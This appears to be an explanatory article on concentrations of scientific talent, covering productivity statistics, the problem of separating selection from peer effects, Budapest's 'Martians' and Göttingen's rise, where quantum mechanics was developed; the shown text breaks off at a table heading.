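# Concentrated groups of exceptional scientists: Göttingen, Los Alamos, Bell Labs and others

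## How can the contribution of a group of exceptional scientists be measured?

A concentration of talent consists of many exceptional researchers who work in one institution or are in regular contact with one another. Several famous ones formed in the twentieth century. Mathematicians and physicists at the University of Göttingen, in Germany, worked out much of quantum mechanics in the 1920s. During the Second World War, the British and American governments brought scientists together to read enemy ciphers, develop radar and build atomic bombs. Staff at Bell Labs, a laboratory run by the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor. Budapest is slightly different because an unusual number of leading mathematicians and physicists grew up there but made their careers abroad.

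| Place | Years | Field | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest, Hungary | about 1890–1930 | Mathematics, physics | City of origin (schools and universities) |
| Göttingen, Germany | about 1895–1933 | Mathematics, physics | University |
| Bell Labs, New York and New Jersey | 1925 to the early 1980s | Communications, electronics, physics | Company laboratory |
| Bletchley Park, England | 1939–1945 | Codebreaking | Wartime government centre |
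| MIT Radiation Laboratory, Massachusetts | 1940–1945 | Radar | Wartime laboratory |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 1943–1945 | Atomic weapons | Wartime laboratory |

The table gives the years for which each place is best known; the university at Göttingen, Los Alamos and Bell Labs all carried on afterwards. All six groups have a reputation for achieving far more than their members would have achieved if scattered. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the same people would have done apart. People cite these groups in debates about AI because AI companies may one day run large numbers of systems that do research better than any human, a larger concentration of talent than any in the table. How much that would speed up discovery depends partly on how much of the historical groups' success came from their members' ability and how much came from money, machines and good timing.

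### How uneven scientific output is

The belief that a few people can matter so much is based on differences in how much researchers produce, which are far larger than those in most other kinds of work. William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, counted publications at several large laboratories, including Los Alamos, in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He found that some individuals published at least fifty times as fast as others. The 161 men in his Los Alamos sample had 258 publications, an average of 1.6 each.

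Ordinary differences between people can produce gaps of this size if research requires several abilities at once and a weakness in any of them holds back the rest. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight steps, from choosing a problem to writing up the answer, ends up about 25 times as productive, because the advantages multiply (1.5⁸ is roughly 25). Zener (1968) fitted a theoretical curve to Shockley's Los Alamos figures and concluded that three basic factors would account for their shape. The number pleased him because he had told students for years that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, but he admitted that he had not yet identified the three factors.

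Later counts also find that a small share of scientists produces much of the output. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) divides the credit for a joint paper among its authors and finds that the most productive 20% write about 80% of the papers. *Success in Science* (2026) finds somewhat less concentration in eleven European countries, where 10% of scientists produce half of the publications. Citations, the usual measure of a paper's influence, are also concentrated. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) followed four million authors and found that the share of all citations going to the most-cited 1% rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015.

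Even when able scientists are gathered in one place, a few of them receive most of the citations. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) uses Google Scholar data for eight universities, leaving out anyone with fewer than 500 citations and counting only the citations above that threshold. At Cambridge, the top tenth of the remaining scientists held about 65% of the citations and the bottom half held under 4%. The split at Princeton was even more unequal. Citations are also unevenly spread across each scientist's own articles. For fifteen Nobel laureates, the top tenth of their articles drew 71% of the citations on average, and the bottom half drew under 3%. A famous laboratory therefore usually owes its reputation to a small part of the work of a few members.

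These figures measure attention and volume, which are imperfect indicators of quality. Bernhard Riemann, one of the most important mathematicians of the nineteenth century, published only 19 papers before he died at 39. By Shockley's reckoning that still put him in the top quarter of his century's scientists, but a bare count would rank him below many forgotten ones. Citation counts can instead overstate a scientist's contribution, because early fame can attract further citations. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, Andersen suggests that citations may bring grants and contacts, which bring more citations, but he adds that he cannot determine from his data why citations are becoming more concentrated.

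Anyone assembling a group needs to know how much of these differences could have been predicted beforehand. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, guesses in its review *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that predictable differences are smaller than the record of past output suggests, though still large in some fields. The review finds the clearest evidence in science, where scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications. A recruiter can therefore select for talent to some degree, but much of the difference between a great career and a good one cannot be predicted at hiring.

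### Four explanations of a group's success

Selection means that a group looks productive because it admitted people who would have been productive anywhere. A peer effect is a change in one scientist's output caused by the presence or quality of colleagues, who may spot an error, share a technique or set a standard that others feel obliged to meet, but may also hoard results and damage a collaboration. Complementary inputs are the things researchers need besides their own ability, such as equipment, materials, data, assistants or factories. Timing refers to the state of the field, since some problems become solvable when a new instrument or body of data arrives, and whoever is at work then will look brilliant. The MIT Radiation Laboratory opened in the same year that British scientists brought a powerful new source of microwaves to America, and the same physicists could have done far less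 with radar in 1935.

Suppose a new institute hires ten scientists who would each publish five papers a year wherever they worked, and together they publish 60 in a year. Selection accounts for 50 of these. The other 10 need another explanation, such as colleagues, equipment or timing. If we compared the institute with an ordinary department, where ten people publish 20 papers a year, we would credit it with 40 extra papers, when it was responsible for at most 10.

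Nobody can observe how many papers each member would have written alone, and a small error in the assumed figure of five greatly changes the result. If the true figure is 5.5, the institute's own contribution falls by half, and if it is 6, the contribution is zero.

One cannot always divide the remaining 10 papers either. If a machine is useful only to people clever enough to run it, and they can do little without it, then taking away either loses the same papers, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage belongs to each. One can still look for the bottleneck, the step or input that limits the pace of the whole project. If a laboratory is waiting for a factory to deliver uranium, hiring another theorist will not speed it up.

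Comparing scientists only with similar colleagues at the same institution can remove the institution's effect on their work along with the effect of selection. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) finds that professors who trained abroad write more papers that rank among the top 1% by citations than their American-trained colleagues do. Within the same institution, field, rank and year, that lead shrinks by 96%, while about four-fifths of their lead in the total number of papers remains. Strong universities may make people write better papers, or they may hire people who would have written them anyway, and the drop fits both explanations equally well.

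Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate the effect of a department from its selection of productive people. They paired computer scientists who had trained in similarly prestigious departments and had published similar amounts, but who took their first faculty jobs in departments of different standing. Over the next five years, the one in the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average, but published more in only 57% of the pairs, so some large gains pull up the average. When they instead matched people by workplace, those with more prestigious doctorates published no more than the others, although their papers were cited more. People hired by a department ten places higher in the ranking had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before hiring, which suggests that the top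 departments were not picking people who were already much more productive.

This may not settle the matter, because hiring committees also read letters of recommendation and meet the candidates, which databases don't record. If committees can tell from these who will do well, part of the 5.1 papers is due to selection. Way and colleagues answer that any such quality should already have shown in the candidate's earlier publications. That is a fair answer for diligence or technical skill, but a weaker one for a student whose adviser knows that a major result is half finished.

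Even if the whole gain came from the workplace, it need not have come from brilliant colleagues. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, point to a complementary input, the students and postdoctoral researchers supported by research funding. Their data cover 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines. Professors wrote 1.92 papers a year in fields where they normally publish with their own research group, against 1.05 in other fields, but in both they wrote only about three-quarters of a paper a year without group members. In the fields where group work is the norm, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had about four times as many funded researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth, but those researchers were hardly more productive individually.

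Zhang and colleagues then followed 778 professors who changed university in mid-career. By the third and fourth years, those who moved to places with more funded labour had groups with about 0.9 more members than those who moved to places with less. This supports the claim that available labour makes groups larger. The claim that larger groups then produce more papers rests on statistical models, and neither paper measures breakthroughs of the kind that made Göttingen famous. Both papers show that an observer could easily mistake the effect of having more staff for the effect of exceptional scientists on one another.

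### What would have happened otherwise

All these comparisons are attempts to estimate a counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group. For the invented institute, it is 10 papers a year. For a single discovery, the natural unit is time. If somebody else would have found the same result two years later, the group made it available two years earlier, which may matter little in pure mathematics and a great deal in a war. The answer also depends on whose gain one counts. A laboratory that hires a great physicist away from a university gains all of that physicist's work, while the world gains only what the move added.

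Multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently reach the same result at about the same time, gives a rough idea of how long the world would have waited for a result without a particular scientist. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, so if either had died young, mathematicians would still have had it within a few years. Some cases go unrecorded because a scientist who learns that a rival has already published will often drop the work. Multiple discovery can also overstate how replaceable a scientist was, since two results that historians treat as the same discovery may differ in ways that mattered to the people who used them. The mathematician John von Neumann reached some of his results at nearly the same time as others did, so his individual contribution is hard to judge.

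Stronger evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor for some people and not for others, so that researchers can estimate the effect of that factor. The best-known one in the history of science came in 1933, when the German government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from the universities. Some departments lost leading members while others lost nobody, and the dismissals were unrelated to how productive the remaining colleagues were about to be. Way and colleagues call the job moves they study a "quasi-natural experiment", and the qualification matters because candidates and departments choose each other.

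### Why lists of great groups cannot show what caused success

Much of the popular writing on the subject instead gathers famous groups and looks for what they had in common. The model for this approach is *Organizing Genius* (1997), by the business professor Warren Bennis and the journalist Patricia Ward Biederman. *Creative Collaboration*, a review of the book in Publishers Weekly, lists its six cases: Disney's animated films, the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto that designed an early user-friendly computer, Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign, the Lockheed aircraft division that built the U-2 spy plane, an arts college in North Carolina, and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The book draws up a list of traits these groups shared, including a strong leader and an enemy to compete against.

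The weakness of the method is survivorship bias, the error of studying only groups remembered for success and ignoring similar groups that failed. If nine in ten laboratories have a forceful director, and the share is the same among successes and failures, then most successful laboratories will have one even if forceful directors don't help. Finding out whether a trait matters therefore requires comparing successful groups with failed ones. *Fundamentals of Science and Technology Public Policymaking*, a set of MIT teaching slides by Bonvillian, includes one failure, the computer maker DEC, alongside seven successes, among them the Radiation Laboratory, Los Alamos and the transistor team at Bell Labs. One failure is too few to tell which of the traits made the difference.

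Those three wartime and post-war cases are also not fully independent. According to Bonvillian, Los Alamos adopted the Radiation Laboratory's way of organising work and took about ten of its leading scientists, and AT&T's Mervin Kelly then modelled post-war Bell Labs on both. If all three had a flat hierarchy and constant discussion, one reason is that the later laboratories copied the earlier ones. Much of the testimony also comes from members looking back. Walter Brattain, one of the transistor's inventors, thought his team "probably one of the greatest research teams ever pulled together on a problem". He may well have been right, but members of a team that had failed would be unlikely to have written down how well they got on.

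Success can also produce the features that seem to explain it, because a group that is winning attracts good recruits, keeps its budget and comes to admire its director. Bennis recognized part of this problem when he observed, according to the management magazine strategy+business, that it is often hard to tell whether the leader shapes the group or the group produces the leader. His remark that great groups often succeed on very limited resources doesn't fit his own list well, since the list includes the Manhattan Project, which cost about two billion dollars at wartime prices.

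Researchers who work with large samples face the same hazard but can reduce it. When Way and colleagues tested whether prestigious departments owe their output to hiring and keeping the most productive people, they limited their sample to 555 professors who had not yet been considered for tenure, a permanent post, because a sample of senior professors would already have lost those whom departments had let go. Historians of six laboratories have no such sample, and the places in the table above are all successes. The nearest substitute is to compare each with a rival that had similar people or money but achieved less. Germany's wartime nuclear programme, for example, had the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg but never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

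## Why did Budapest produce so many leading physicists and mathematicians?

The best-known scientists from Budapest are five men nicknamed "the Martians": the aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán, the physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, and the mathematician John von Neumann. They grew up in prosperous Jewish families in the same part of the city, went to Germany as young men and later settled in the United States.

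| Name | Born | Secondary school | Main German base | Best known for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore von Kármán | 1881 | The Minta | Göttingen | Aerodynamics |
| Leo Szilard | 1898 | A *reáliskola* (science-based school) | Berlin | The nuclear chain reaction |
| Eugene Wigner | 1902 | The Lutheran school | Berlin | Quantum theory, nuclear reactors |
| John von Neumann | 1903 | The Lutheran school | Berlin | Mathematics, computer design |
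| Edward Teller | 1908 | The Minta | Leipzig | The hydrogen bomb |

The nickname began as a joke. Marx's *The Martians' Vision of the Future* repeats a version from the biologist Francis Crick, in which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why beings from other planets had not yet reached Earth. Szilard replied that they had, "but they call themselves Hungarians".

Longer lists also include the mathematicians George Pólya (born 1887) and Paul Erdős (born 1913). Friedman, in *The Martian Gene*, counts 23 people born between 1881 and 1929, with eight Nobel prizes among them. He starts from a Wikipedia list that defines the group as scientists of Hungarian Jewish descent, so we cannot use it to judge whether Budapest's gifted children were all Jewish. Marx also includes two Nobel laureates from Budapest who were not Jewish: Georg von Békésy, who worked on hearing, and Albert Szent-Györgyi, who isolated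 vitamin C.

### The schools and László Rátz

The gimnázium was a selective secondary school that took pupils from about the age of ten. In *Teaching and Learning Science in Hungary, 1867–1945*, Frank (2011) traces the best of these schools to a deliberate effort to copy Germany. In 1869 the education minister sent Mór Kármán, Theodore's father, to Leipzig to study how Germans trained teachers. Kármán returned in 1872 and founded the Minta, or "model" school, where university students practised teaching.

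Theodore von Kármán remembered starting Latin at the Minta school by copying inscriptions from the city's statues and churches, then working out the grammar from them. In mathematics his class plotted Hungary's wheat harvests and looked for the rate of change, which brought them close to calculus. The Lutheran school had teachers of nearly university standard, and about two-thirds of them published in scholarly journals. László Rátz, who taught mathematics there to both von Neumann and Wigner, added functions and elementary calculus to the course.

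Rátz's teaching cannot explain the whole group, because he never taught three of the five. Scott Alexander adds in his 2017 essay *The Atomic Bomb Considered As Hungarian High School Science Fair Project* that John Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel Prize for game theory, attended the Lutheran school, but Rátz did not teach him. The two famous schools cannot explain the whole group either, since Szilard went to neither. A third school two miles away, the Berzsenyi, taught Pólya, the computer scientist John Kemeny and Andrew Grove, who later ran the chip maker Intel. If schooling made the difference, it must have been something many Budapest schools shared.

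But the same schools also taught many children who were not Jewish. Frank's figures for about 1930 put Jewish pupils at roughly a quarter of the boys in Budapest's secondary schools, though the share was probably higher when the Martians were pupils. Even if half the pupils had been Jewish, five scientists picked at random from those schools would all be Jewish only one time in 32. Alexander concludes that the schools "totally failed to work their magic on Gentiles", which goes too far, given that Békésy and Szent-Györgyi were not Jewish. He also ignores how the lists came about. Jewish scientists had much more reason to emigrate, and a Hungarian who became famous in America was more likely to be listed.

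### The competition and the student journal

In 1894 the Hungarian mathematical and physical society, founded by the physicist Loránd Eötvös, started an annual contest for pupils who had just finished secondary school. The questions covered only school mathematics but required ingenuity. The organisers reported the names of the winners and their teachers to the education ministry. That year Dániel Arany, a teacher in the provincial city of Győr, also founded a monthly journal of problems for pupils, now known as KöMaL. Rátz edited it from 1896 to 1914.

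Pólya named the journal, the contest and the Budapest professor Lipót Fejér as the specific reasons Hungary produced so many mathematicians. Fejér taught Erdős and Gábor Szegő, who later became a professor at Stanford. Pólya's more general reason was that mathematics is "the cheapest science", which mattered because Hungary was fairly poor.

The contest and the journal were national, so they help explain why Hungary did well, but not why so many of the people who later became eminent came from Budapest. A contest for school-leavers identifies ability that already exists, although the prospect of entering it may have kept pupils working on hard problems for years beforehand. The contest and the journal explain the success of the mathematicians better than that of the physicists, who received their decisive training in Germany.

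### Wealth, emancipation and private teaching

In 1867 Austria agreed to share its empire with a self-governing Hungary, and the Hungarian parliament gave Jews full civil rights. Budapest then grew from about 270,000 people in 1869 to 880,000 in 1910, and Jews made up between a fifth and a quarter of its population. Hargittai writes in *The Martians of Science* that the Hungarian nobility kept the civil service and the army for itself and left the professions open. Marx says that by 1900 more than half of the country's lawyers and doctors had Jewish roots.

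Following the historian William McCagg, author of *Jewish Nobles and Geniuses in Modern Hungary* (1972), Frank argues that the first generation of assimilated Jews made money and the next could devote itself to learning. The Martians' families fit this pattern well. Von Neumann's father received a title of nobility in 1913, and Kármán's in 1907. A professorship also brought social acceptance, and Frank reports that many middle-class Jewish families steered at least one son towards an academic career.

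This explanation accounts for the timing better than the schools do, because children born soon after 1880 were the first whose parents had enough money and security for them to study something as unprofitable as physics. It also helps explain why so many came from Budapest, where the wealthier families gathered. It does less to explain why some of them achieved so much, since most sons of such families became competent doctors and lawyers, in Vienna and Berlin as well as in Budapest.

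Money also paid for private tutors at home. Friedman reports Thomas Snodgrass's view that tutors, and schools far better than today's American ones, explain more than Alexander thinks. Alexander's main evidence against the schools as an explanation is that von Neumann knew calculus and several languages by age ten, before he entered the gimnázium. This shows that Rátz didn't create his talent. But good tutoring at home might also put a child that far ahead, so the example can't separate the effect of tutoring from that of inborn ability.

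Other prodigies had little formal tutoring but grew up among books and equipment. Erdős, whose parents both taught mathematics, learned from textbooks at home. Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, repeated published experiments with his brother in a home laboratory. But rich families all over Europe hired tutors and bought books, so home teaching better explains why the Martians came from such families than why they came from Budapest.

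### The hypothesis of inherited ability

Alexander prefers a genetic explanation from Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending. They argue that from about 800 to 1700 laws and persecution confined most Ashkenazi Jews, those of central and eastern Europe, to finance, trade and management. In their account, people who did well in these occupations raised more surviving children, which over many generations raised the group's average intelligence. They estimate that this average is now three-quarters to one standard deviation above the European one.

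Their biological evidence comes from inherited diseases that are unusually common among Ashkenazi Jews. A harmful gene can persist if a single copy helps the carrier, as a single copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria. Cochran and his colleagues suggest that single copies of several of these disease genes help the brain develop. They point out that Israelis with Gaucher's disease, one of these conditions, were about 15 times as likely as the average Israeli to work in fields such as science and engineering.

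Geneticists who criticize this theory think chance could explain the diseases. The Ashkenazi population descends from a small number of medieval founders, and in a small population a rare gene can become common without helping anyone. The occupations of Gaucher patients are also weak evidence about the gene, because they reflect family background too. Comparing carriers with siblings who lack the gene would be a better test. Alexander also admits that torsion dystonia, the condition he thinks is most clearly linked to high intelligence, does not occur among Hungarian Jews. Frank notes that several of the Martians could multiply huge numbers in their heads, but says nobody can prove that such gifts were more common in Hungary than elsewhere in Europe.

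Even if the hypothesis were correct, it could not explain why the cluster appeared when and where it did, because the advantage would have existed for centuries and over a much wider area. In a later post, *Hungarian Education II* (2017), Alexander found that Israel had won more Nobel prizes per head since 2000 than any other country. But it won none in science between 1948 and 2002, and more than half of its laureates may have done their best work abroad. The laureates seem to have needed strong universities, whatever the source of their ability.

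A reader from Budapest, commenting on Friedman's article, points out that a small difference between the averages of two groups becomes a large difference among the very best. If abilities follow a bell curve and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher, about seven times as large a share of that group will score at least four standard deviations above the other group's average. The arithmetic is the same whether the higher average comes from genes, wealthy homes or better teaching, so Jewish overrepresentation among the Martians is not in itself evidence for any of them.

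### Was the cluster larger than expected?

In his most useful test, Alexander counted famous Jewish physicists on the Manhattan Project in two published lists and compared each country's count with its Jewish population in 1933. The rates below are based on his figures.

| Country | Jewish population, 1933 | Physicists in the two lists | Physicists per million Jews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 500,000 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
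| Germany | 500,000 | 2 and 5 | 4 to 10 |
| Austria | 200,000 | 2 and 2 | 10 |
| Poland | 3,000,000 | 2 and 3 | about 1 |

On these figures, Hungary did no better than Germany or Austria, and all three did far better than Poland. Hungary's true rate was probably lower, because the Martians grew up before the peace treaty of 1920 took away about two-thirds of its territory, when its Jewish population was larger. Alexander estimates that 5% of Hungarians were Jewish in 1900, which would mean about 850,000 people and a rate of about five per million.

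Budapest's 200,000 or so Jews supplied all four Hungarian physicists on the lists, while Austria's Jews, who were about as numerous and lived almost entirely in Vienna, supplied two. That difference could easily be luck. The lists also leave out pure mathematicians, and if Budapest had a real surplus, it would most likely be in mathematics.

### The 1920 quota and the move to Germany

Defeat in the First World War led to a brief communist government in Hungary in 1919. A violent reaction followed, in which nationalists blamed Jews for the revolution. In September 1920 parliament passed the numerus clausus, a law that limited each "race" or nationality to its share of the population among university students. Jews made up 6% of the population but, according to *Wien und die jüdische Erfahrung 1900-1938*, almost 30% of university students and as many as half of medical students. The historian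 Mária Kovács finds that by the mid-1920s there were too few Christian applicants to fill the places from which the law had excluded Jews.

The quota's effect on emigration is harder to measure. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that government statisticians played down the effect by showing that 9.6% of Hungarian students were abroad, compared with 9% in 1913–14. Liberal newspapers objected that the earlier figure covered the whole of pre-war Hungary.

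Ambitious Hungarians had been going to Germany for decades before the quota, so it cannot be the original reason they went. Fejér studied in Berlin in 1899–1900, and von Kármán went to Göttingen, then the leading centre of mathematics, in 1906. Szilard left for Berlin several months before the law passed, when nationalist students were already threatening Jews at his university. Von Neumann enrolled at the University of Budapest despite the quota and took his doctorate there in 1926, while also studying chemistry in Berlin and Zürich. Anti-Semitism and poor prospects at home led the younger men to settle abroad after studying there.

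Moving to Germany had a large effect on what Szilard, Wigner, von Neumann and Teller achieved. The first three attended the physics colloquia in Berlin, and Teller joined Werner Heisenberg's group in Leipzig, while physicists in both cities were working out quantum mechanics. Hargittai calls this the turning point in their lives and thinks that leaving Hungary early was an advantage. Mathematicians of the same background who stayed, such as Fejér and Frigyes Riesz, did important work but became much less famous.

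Some of the émigrés thought that insecurity had driven them. Von Neumann spoke of "the necessity to produce the unusual or else face extinction". The physicist Nicholas Kurti told Marx that he didn't think the émigrés were much more talented than students in the West, but that they knew they could not go back. Jews in Poland and Russia lived with at least as much insecurity and produced far fewer famous physicists per head. Insecurity may therefore have made people who already had education and money more ambitious, but it was not enough without those advantages.

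### Did the same schools go on producing such people?

The contest and KöMaL survive, and Friedman's Hungarian reader says that a handful of elite schools still compete for the best pupils and teachers. No later group of Budapest physicists has matched the Martians, but Hungary has kept producing leading mathematicians, including Endre Szemerédi and László Lovász, who both won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In *Hungarian Education III*, Alexander's overall view is that Hungarian education "isn't systemically magic".

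The later record is not a fair test of the schools, however, because so much else changed. Many of the best scientists emigrated between the wars, and in 1944 the Germans and their Hungarian collaborators deported most of the country's Jews outside Budapest to Auschwitz and killed thousands more in the city. The communist government closed the Lutheran school in 1952, and it did not reopen until 1989. Frank says that the University of Budapest, which he ranks among the world's top fifteen at the end of the nineteenth century, had fallen to between 301st and 400th in one international ranking by the 2000s. Mathematics stayed strong through all this, which suggests that the contests and journals had some effect of their own, at least in mathematics, which needed little money.

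### The 1939 letter to Roosevelt

The five men were friends but mostly worked apart, and their most famous joint action was political. Szilard had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, while living in England. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in late 1938, he and Wigner feared that Germany would build a bomb and might obtain uranium from the Belgian Congo.

In July 1939 Szilard and Wigner drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, whom Szilard knew well from Berlin and who was friendly with the Belgian royal family. Einstein had not considered a chain reaction in uranium but understood the danger at once. He dictated a letter of warning to the Belgians in German, and Wigner wrote it down. The economist Alexander Sachs then offered to take a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, so Szilard drafted a longer one and went back to Einstein, this time with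 Teller driving. Einstein signed the letter, dated 2 August, and Sachs brought it to Roosevelt on 11 October, after war had broken out in Europe.

Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and Szilard, Wigner and Teller all attended its first meeting. *The Martians of Science* (CERN Courier, 2009), a review of Hargittai's book, probably overstates the letter's effect when it credits Szilard with triggering the Manhattan Project. The committee's first grant was only $6,000, and the American government committed to a full-scale effort only in late 1941, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible. The letter gave the government an early start on the subject and brought the émigrés into official discussions, but it may have sped up the project by no more than some months.

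During the war Szilard worked with Fermi on the first nuclear reactor, and Wigner led the design of the much larger reactors that made plutonium. Teller and von Neumann contributed to the bomb at Los Alamos. Marx records that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disliked von Neumann and Wigner speaking Hungarian on the telephone because his security staff could not understand it. After 1945 their politics diverged. Teller and von Neumann worked on the hydrogen bomb, Wigner campaigned for civil defence, and Szilard spent his last years trying to slow the arms race.

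## What made Göttingen the centre of mathematics and quantum physics?

Göttingen is a small university town in central Germany. In 1903 its university had only 121 teachers and about 1,500 students. It was nevertheless one of the world's leading centres of mathematics until 1933. In 1925 three of its physicists worked out the first full version of quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms behave.

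Göttingen already had a strong mathematical tradition. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the greatest mathematician of his time, studied there from 1795 and, according to the EMS Newsletter (2016), chose it over his local university for its books. Riemann later held Gauss's chair. But by the 1880s Berlin had overtaken it, so tradition alone does not explain Göttingen's later rise.

### Klein, Hilbert and the ministry

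Felix Klein, a geometer, took a chair at Göttingen in 1886. A breakdown four years earlier had ended his best period of research, and he had turned to organizing. A short history from TU Graz, an Austrian university, suggests that Klein's greatest achievement was bringing David Hilbert to Göttingen in 1895 and keeping him there. Hilbert had already made his name in Königsberg, so Klein was selecting proven talent.

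Klein worked closely with Friedrich Althoff, the official who controlled university appointments in Prussia. When Berlin offered Hilbert a chair in 1902, Althoff kept him in Göttingen by creating a third professorship of mathematics for Hilbert's friend Hermann Minkowski. A fourth chair, for applied mathematics, followed in 1904. When Minkowski died in 1909, Edmund Landau, a specialist in prime numbers, succeeded him.

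Klein also raised money from industry. In 1898 he and a group of manufacturers founded an association that paid for applied research at the university. The engineer Ludwig Prandtl arrived in 1904. His explanation of how a thin layer of slowed air forms next to a wing became a foundation of aerodynamics. He taught von Kármán, and in 1925 he became the first director of a separate institute for fluid mechanics.

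Historians disagree about how well Klein's practical interests fitted with Hilbert's abstract ones. Herbert Mehrtens presented the two men as leaders of opposing camps, with Hilbert on the modern side. Bair, Błaszczyk and colleagues (2018) argue in *Klein vs Mehrtens* that the two were allies who both wanted mathematics to be broader than the style practised in Berlin. Klein advanced the careers of several very abstract mathematicians, which supports this view.

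Emmy Noether had worked unpaid at the mathematics institute in Erlangen for seven years when Klein and Hilbert invited her to Göttingen in 1915. The university would not let a woman lecture in her own right, so Hilbert announced the courses under his name and she gave them as his assistant (*Colloquium*, 2019). In 1918 she published the theorem physicists know her for. It shows that whenever the laws of a system stay the same under a continuous change, some quantity is conserved. For example, if the laws do not change over time, energy is conserved.

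In the 1920s Noether turned to algebra. She studied what follows from a few general rules for adding and multiplying, so that a single proof could cover numbers, polynomials and much else. Her students and visitors took this approach to other universities, partly through *Moderne Algebra*, a textbook that the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden based on her lectures and those of Emil Artin in Hamburg. Her school developed without a full professorship or much money, so it is probably the best evidence that Göttingen's results came from people and the contact between them rather than from money.

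### The reading room, the colloquium and the Rockefeller building

Klein set up a reading room where students could use books and journals freely, and he left written copies of his lectures there. Speakers at his seminar wrote up their talks in record books, which the library still keeps. *The Felix Klein Protocols*, by Chislenko and Tschinkel, describes a locked cabinet of several hundred mostly handwritten volumes that document the centre's history.

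Richard Courant, a former student of Hilbert, took over Klein's role as organizer in the 1920s and obtained money from the Rockefeller Foundation for a new building. In 1929 a local newspaper described the project as "Felix Klein's idea - Rockefeller's money". The University of Göttingen's *Construction of the Mathematical Institute* records that the Prussian state hesitated to accept the gift because it would have to pay for the upkeep during a financial crisis. The building had lecture rooms, a library and rooms for visiting scholars. It opened about thirty years after Göttingen became famous, so it can't have caused that fame, though it may have helped to keep visitors coming.

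Saunders Mac Lane, an American who took his doctorate at Göttingen, describes the routine there in *Mathematics at Göttingen under the Nazis*. Tea and a display of the latest journals came before each weekly colloquium. Assistants worked on the manuscript of a textbook by Courant and Hilbert, and Mac Lane wrote up the lecture notes for a course by Hermann Weyl, Hilbert's successor. Artin came from Hamburg to explain his work, and Oswald Veblen came from Princeton. When a public holiday was about to close the institute, Noether led her class up a hill to a coffee house to talk about algebra.

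Visitors could expect blunt criticism. When Richard von Mises, a professor in Berlin, gave an evening lecture on his theory of probability, Hilbert and several others denounced it. Such a group finds mistakes quickly, but it may also discourage an outsider with a sound but unfinished idea. Mac Lane calls the institute a "dynamic and successful model of a top mathematical center". He was a grateful former student writing about sixty years later, but he could check his memory of 1933 against letters he had sent home at the time.

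### Quantum mechanics in 1925

Max Born became professor of theoretical physics at Göttingen in 1921 and secured a chair for his friend James Franck, an experimenter who studied collisions between electrons and atoms. Their institutes were later next door to the mathematicians' new building.

Both men worked with a model of the atom that Niels Bohr had proposed in Copenhagen in 1913. In this model, electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and an atom gives off light of a definite frequency when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. The model worked for hydrogen, which has one electron, but gave wrong answers for heavier atoms. *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (Heilbron and Rovelli, 2023) shows that by 1924 several physicists had come to doubt the orbits and wanted a theory that used only observable quantities, such as the frequency and brightness of the light. Wolfgang Pauli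 set out this programme in a letter to Bohr that December. Born and his young assistant Pascual Jordan announced the same principle in a paper of June 1925.

Werner Heisenberg, then 23, took the decisive step that month on the island of Helgoland, where he had gone to escape hay fever. In classical physics, any repeating motion can be written as a sum of simple vibrations. Heisenberg replaced each vibration with a number for a jump between two energy levels, so that the electron's position became a table with one entry for every pair of levels.

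He then needed a rule for multiplying two such tables, and he took it from the light itself. The frequency for a jump from level 5 to level 2 equals the frequency for 5 to 4 plus the frequency for 4 to 2. Heisenberg therefore found the 5-to-2 entry of a product by going through every possible intermediate level, multiplying the entry for the first jump by the entry for the second, and adding up the results. In symbols,

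(ab)(n, m) = Σₖ a(n, k) · b(k, m).

With this rule, a times b generally does not equal b times a, which troubled him. He tested the method on a simple vibrating system and got sensible energies. In July he gave the manuscript to Born, unsure whether it was any good.

Born soon recognized the rule as matrix multiplication, which mathematicians had used for decades and few physicists knew. He then rewrote Heisenberg's condition on the electron's motion as a formula for the matrices of momentum (p) and position (q):

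pq − qp = (h/2πi) · 1

Here h is Planck's constant, i is the square root of −1, and the final 1 is a matrix with ones along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Born could not prove that the other entries were zero. He asked Pauli for help, but Pauli refused because he thought Göttingen mathematics would spoil Heisenberg's physical ideas. Jordan, who was 22, quickly found the proof.

Heisenberg was by then in Copenhagen, and *Quantization is a mystery* (2012) says he joined the work by letter. He wanted to begin with physical applications, while Born and Jordan wanted to develop the mathematics first. The three men's joint paper in November gave a complete theory, but it was very hard to use. Despite his contempt for the mathematics, Pauli used the theory to derive the energy levels of hydrogen, which took him weeks of hard work.

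Jordan later claimed that Born had spent most of the collaboration in a sanatorium, but other evidence shows that Born was well enough to lecture on the theory in America that winter. Heilbron and Rovelli conclude that the surviving evidence doesn't allow a safe judgement on how to divide the credit between Born and Jordan.

### Dirac, Schrödinger and what Göttingen added

Physicists in two other cities produced equivalent theories within months. The dates below are those on which the journals received the papers.

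| Date | Author and place | Result |
|---|---|---|
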